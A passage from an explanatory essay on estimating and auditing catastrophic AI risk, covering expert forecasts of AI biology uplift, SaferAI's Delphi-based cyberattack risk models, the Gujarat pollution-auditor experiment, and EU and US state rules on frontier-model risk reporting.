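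An expert who doubled every figure would still show a fivefold rise between the first condition and the second, because exaggerating by a constant factor doesn't change the ratio. The same applies to the trend in Anthropic staff's estimates of their coding speed-up. The ratio would change if an expert skewed only the answer about safeguards, and an expert who sells DNA screening would have a reason to do that.

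The median expert thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but tests with the research group SecureBio suggested that OpenAI's o3 had met this condition by April 2025. The experts' second answer, 1.5%, is therefore a better guide to their view than the baseline, or their third answer is if the precautions are in place. The 1.5% figure may still be wrong, as a test result may matter less in a real laboratory than the experts assumed. Epidemics of this size are also too rare to score the forecasts soon.

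### A risk model built with Delphi rounds

A single question about a catastrophe doesn't show the steps that lead to it, so SaferAI, a French non-profit, breaks the question up, much as a probabilistic risk assessment does for a machine. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) built nine models of different kinds of cyberattack. Each model combines the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed, and the damage when they do. Experts see how well an AI system performs on a standard test, then estimate how access to such a system would change each quantity.

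SaferAI collected some of these estimates with the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. The experts first answer separately and give reasons. An organiser then shows everyone the answers and reasons without names, and the experts revise their answers. This process may repeat. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague or change one's mind.

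Suppose five experts estimate the chance that an AI-assisted attack succeeds.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 5% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 60% | 10% | 21% |
| Second round | 8% | 10% | 12% | 18% | 25% | 12% | 14.6% |

After the first round, expert E explains that she had imagined targets with no security staff. The others point out that most targets have some, and she lowers her estimate. Expert A had overlooked how easily attackers could try again, so he raises his estimate.

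Suppose, without AI, 20 groups each make five attempts a year, 10% succeed, and each success does $2 million of damage. Expected damage is 20 × 5 × 0.10 × $2 million, or $20 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups to 25 and the attempts to eight, and the panel's second median is right, expected damage rises to 25 × 8 × 0.12 × $2 million, or $48 million. With the first-round mean instead of the second median, it would be $84 million.

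SaferAI uses a range for each quantity instead of one number. It then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a value from every range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the final estimate is. If the simulation draws each value independently, it will understate that uncertainty whenever one mistake, such as overrating AI in general, affects all the quantities.

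Convergence between rounds is useful only if experts revise their estimates for better reasons. They may also move towards the median because they dislike standing out, in which case the second round hides their disagreement. Delphi does not weight experts by past accuracy, although an analyst could add test questions, as the nuclear panels did. SaferAI also used language models to simulate experts, which makes it practical to produce many more estimates, but copies of one model are likely to share its errors.

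Such a model would help address thezvi's objection that nobody outside Anthropic knows what test result would have changed its cyber and biology ratings. If the model were published, a reader could enter a new score and see how much the estimated damage changes. The inputs would still be judgements, and a company that chose the experts could influence the estimate.

### When Gujarat changed who paid the auditors

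The best experimental evidence on outside reviewers comes from Indian factories. The state of Gujarat required certain polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the regulator. The plants chose the auditors and paid them. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment with 473 plants, about half of which they randomly assigned to a new system. It made four changes:

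1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. Other technical staff repeated a random sample of the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke. Repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which suited the plants. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it wasn't. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they too reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference did not come from hiring more honest people. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average.

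AI companies most resemble the Gujarat plants in how they choose their reviewers. Anthropic invited METR, just as a plant chose its own auditor, and METR needs Anthropic's goodwill to be invited again. METR takes no fee, but that removes only part of its dependence on Anthropic. The Gujarat trial changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked all at once, so it can't show whether removing the fee alone would have achieved much.

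Repeat checks are much harder in AI because nobody can directly measure the chance of a catastrophe, whereas a second inspector can hold a probe in the same chimney and get nearly the same reading. Repeat checks work best on the parts of a risk report that others can reproduce, such as test scores, counts of survey answers and incident logs. METR found the miscounted survey answer through such a check.

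Random assignment would be difficult as well. Gujarat had many plants and many qualified auditors, but there are only a few leading AI developers and few groups able to assess them. Learning a company's systems takes weeks, so constant rotation would waste expertise. A regulator could still choose between two or three qualified groups and pay them from a levy on all developers. It could also have a second group recheck a random sample of the work. Auditors in Gujarat knew that such checks might catch false reports, and creating that incentive does not require a large pool of reviewers.

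### What the rules require

The European Union comes closest to requiring forecasts. Its AI Act obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Signatories divide each risk into tiers and must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their existing models have reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution and may draw on surveys or forecasts made jointly with other companies, but signatories must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

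This is a forecast of when a model will become more dangerous. A separate part of the code covers the probability and severity of harm, which companies may describe in words instead of numbers. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company looks for qualified evaluators and finds none. Companies send their full reports to the EU's AI Office, so a regulator can read unpublished evidence.

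These forecasts can be scored. If a company gives a 30% chance that one of its models will reach the next tier by the end of 2027, and one does, its Brier score is 0.49. But the company also helps define the tier and makes the initial decision about whether a model has reached it. The dispute over Anthropic's factor of two shows how much can depend on that decision, so a fair score would require someone outside the company to make it.

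California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. They must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using models internally. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. New York's RAISE Act will require published frameworks from January 2027. Neither law specifies how a company should turn its evidence into a risk rating.

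Illinois goes further and will require annual audits by independent auditors from 2028. An audit that checks only whether a company followed its own framework could miss a badly chosen threshold. If developers also choose and pay their auditors, Illinois will have the same arrangement that failed in Gujarat. In that case, random rechecks by the state would be the simplest protection to add.
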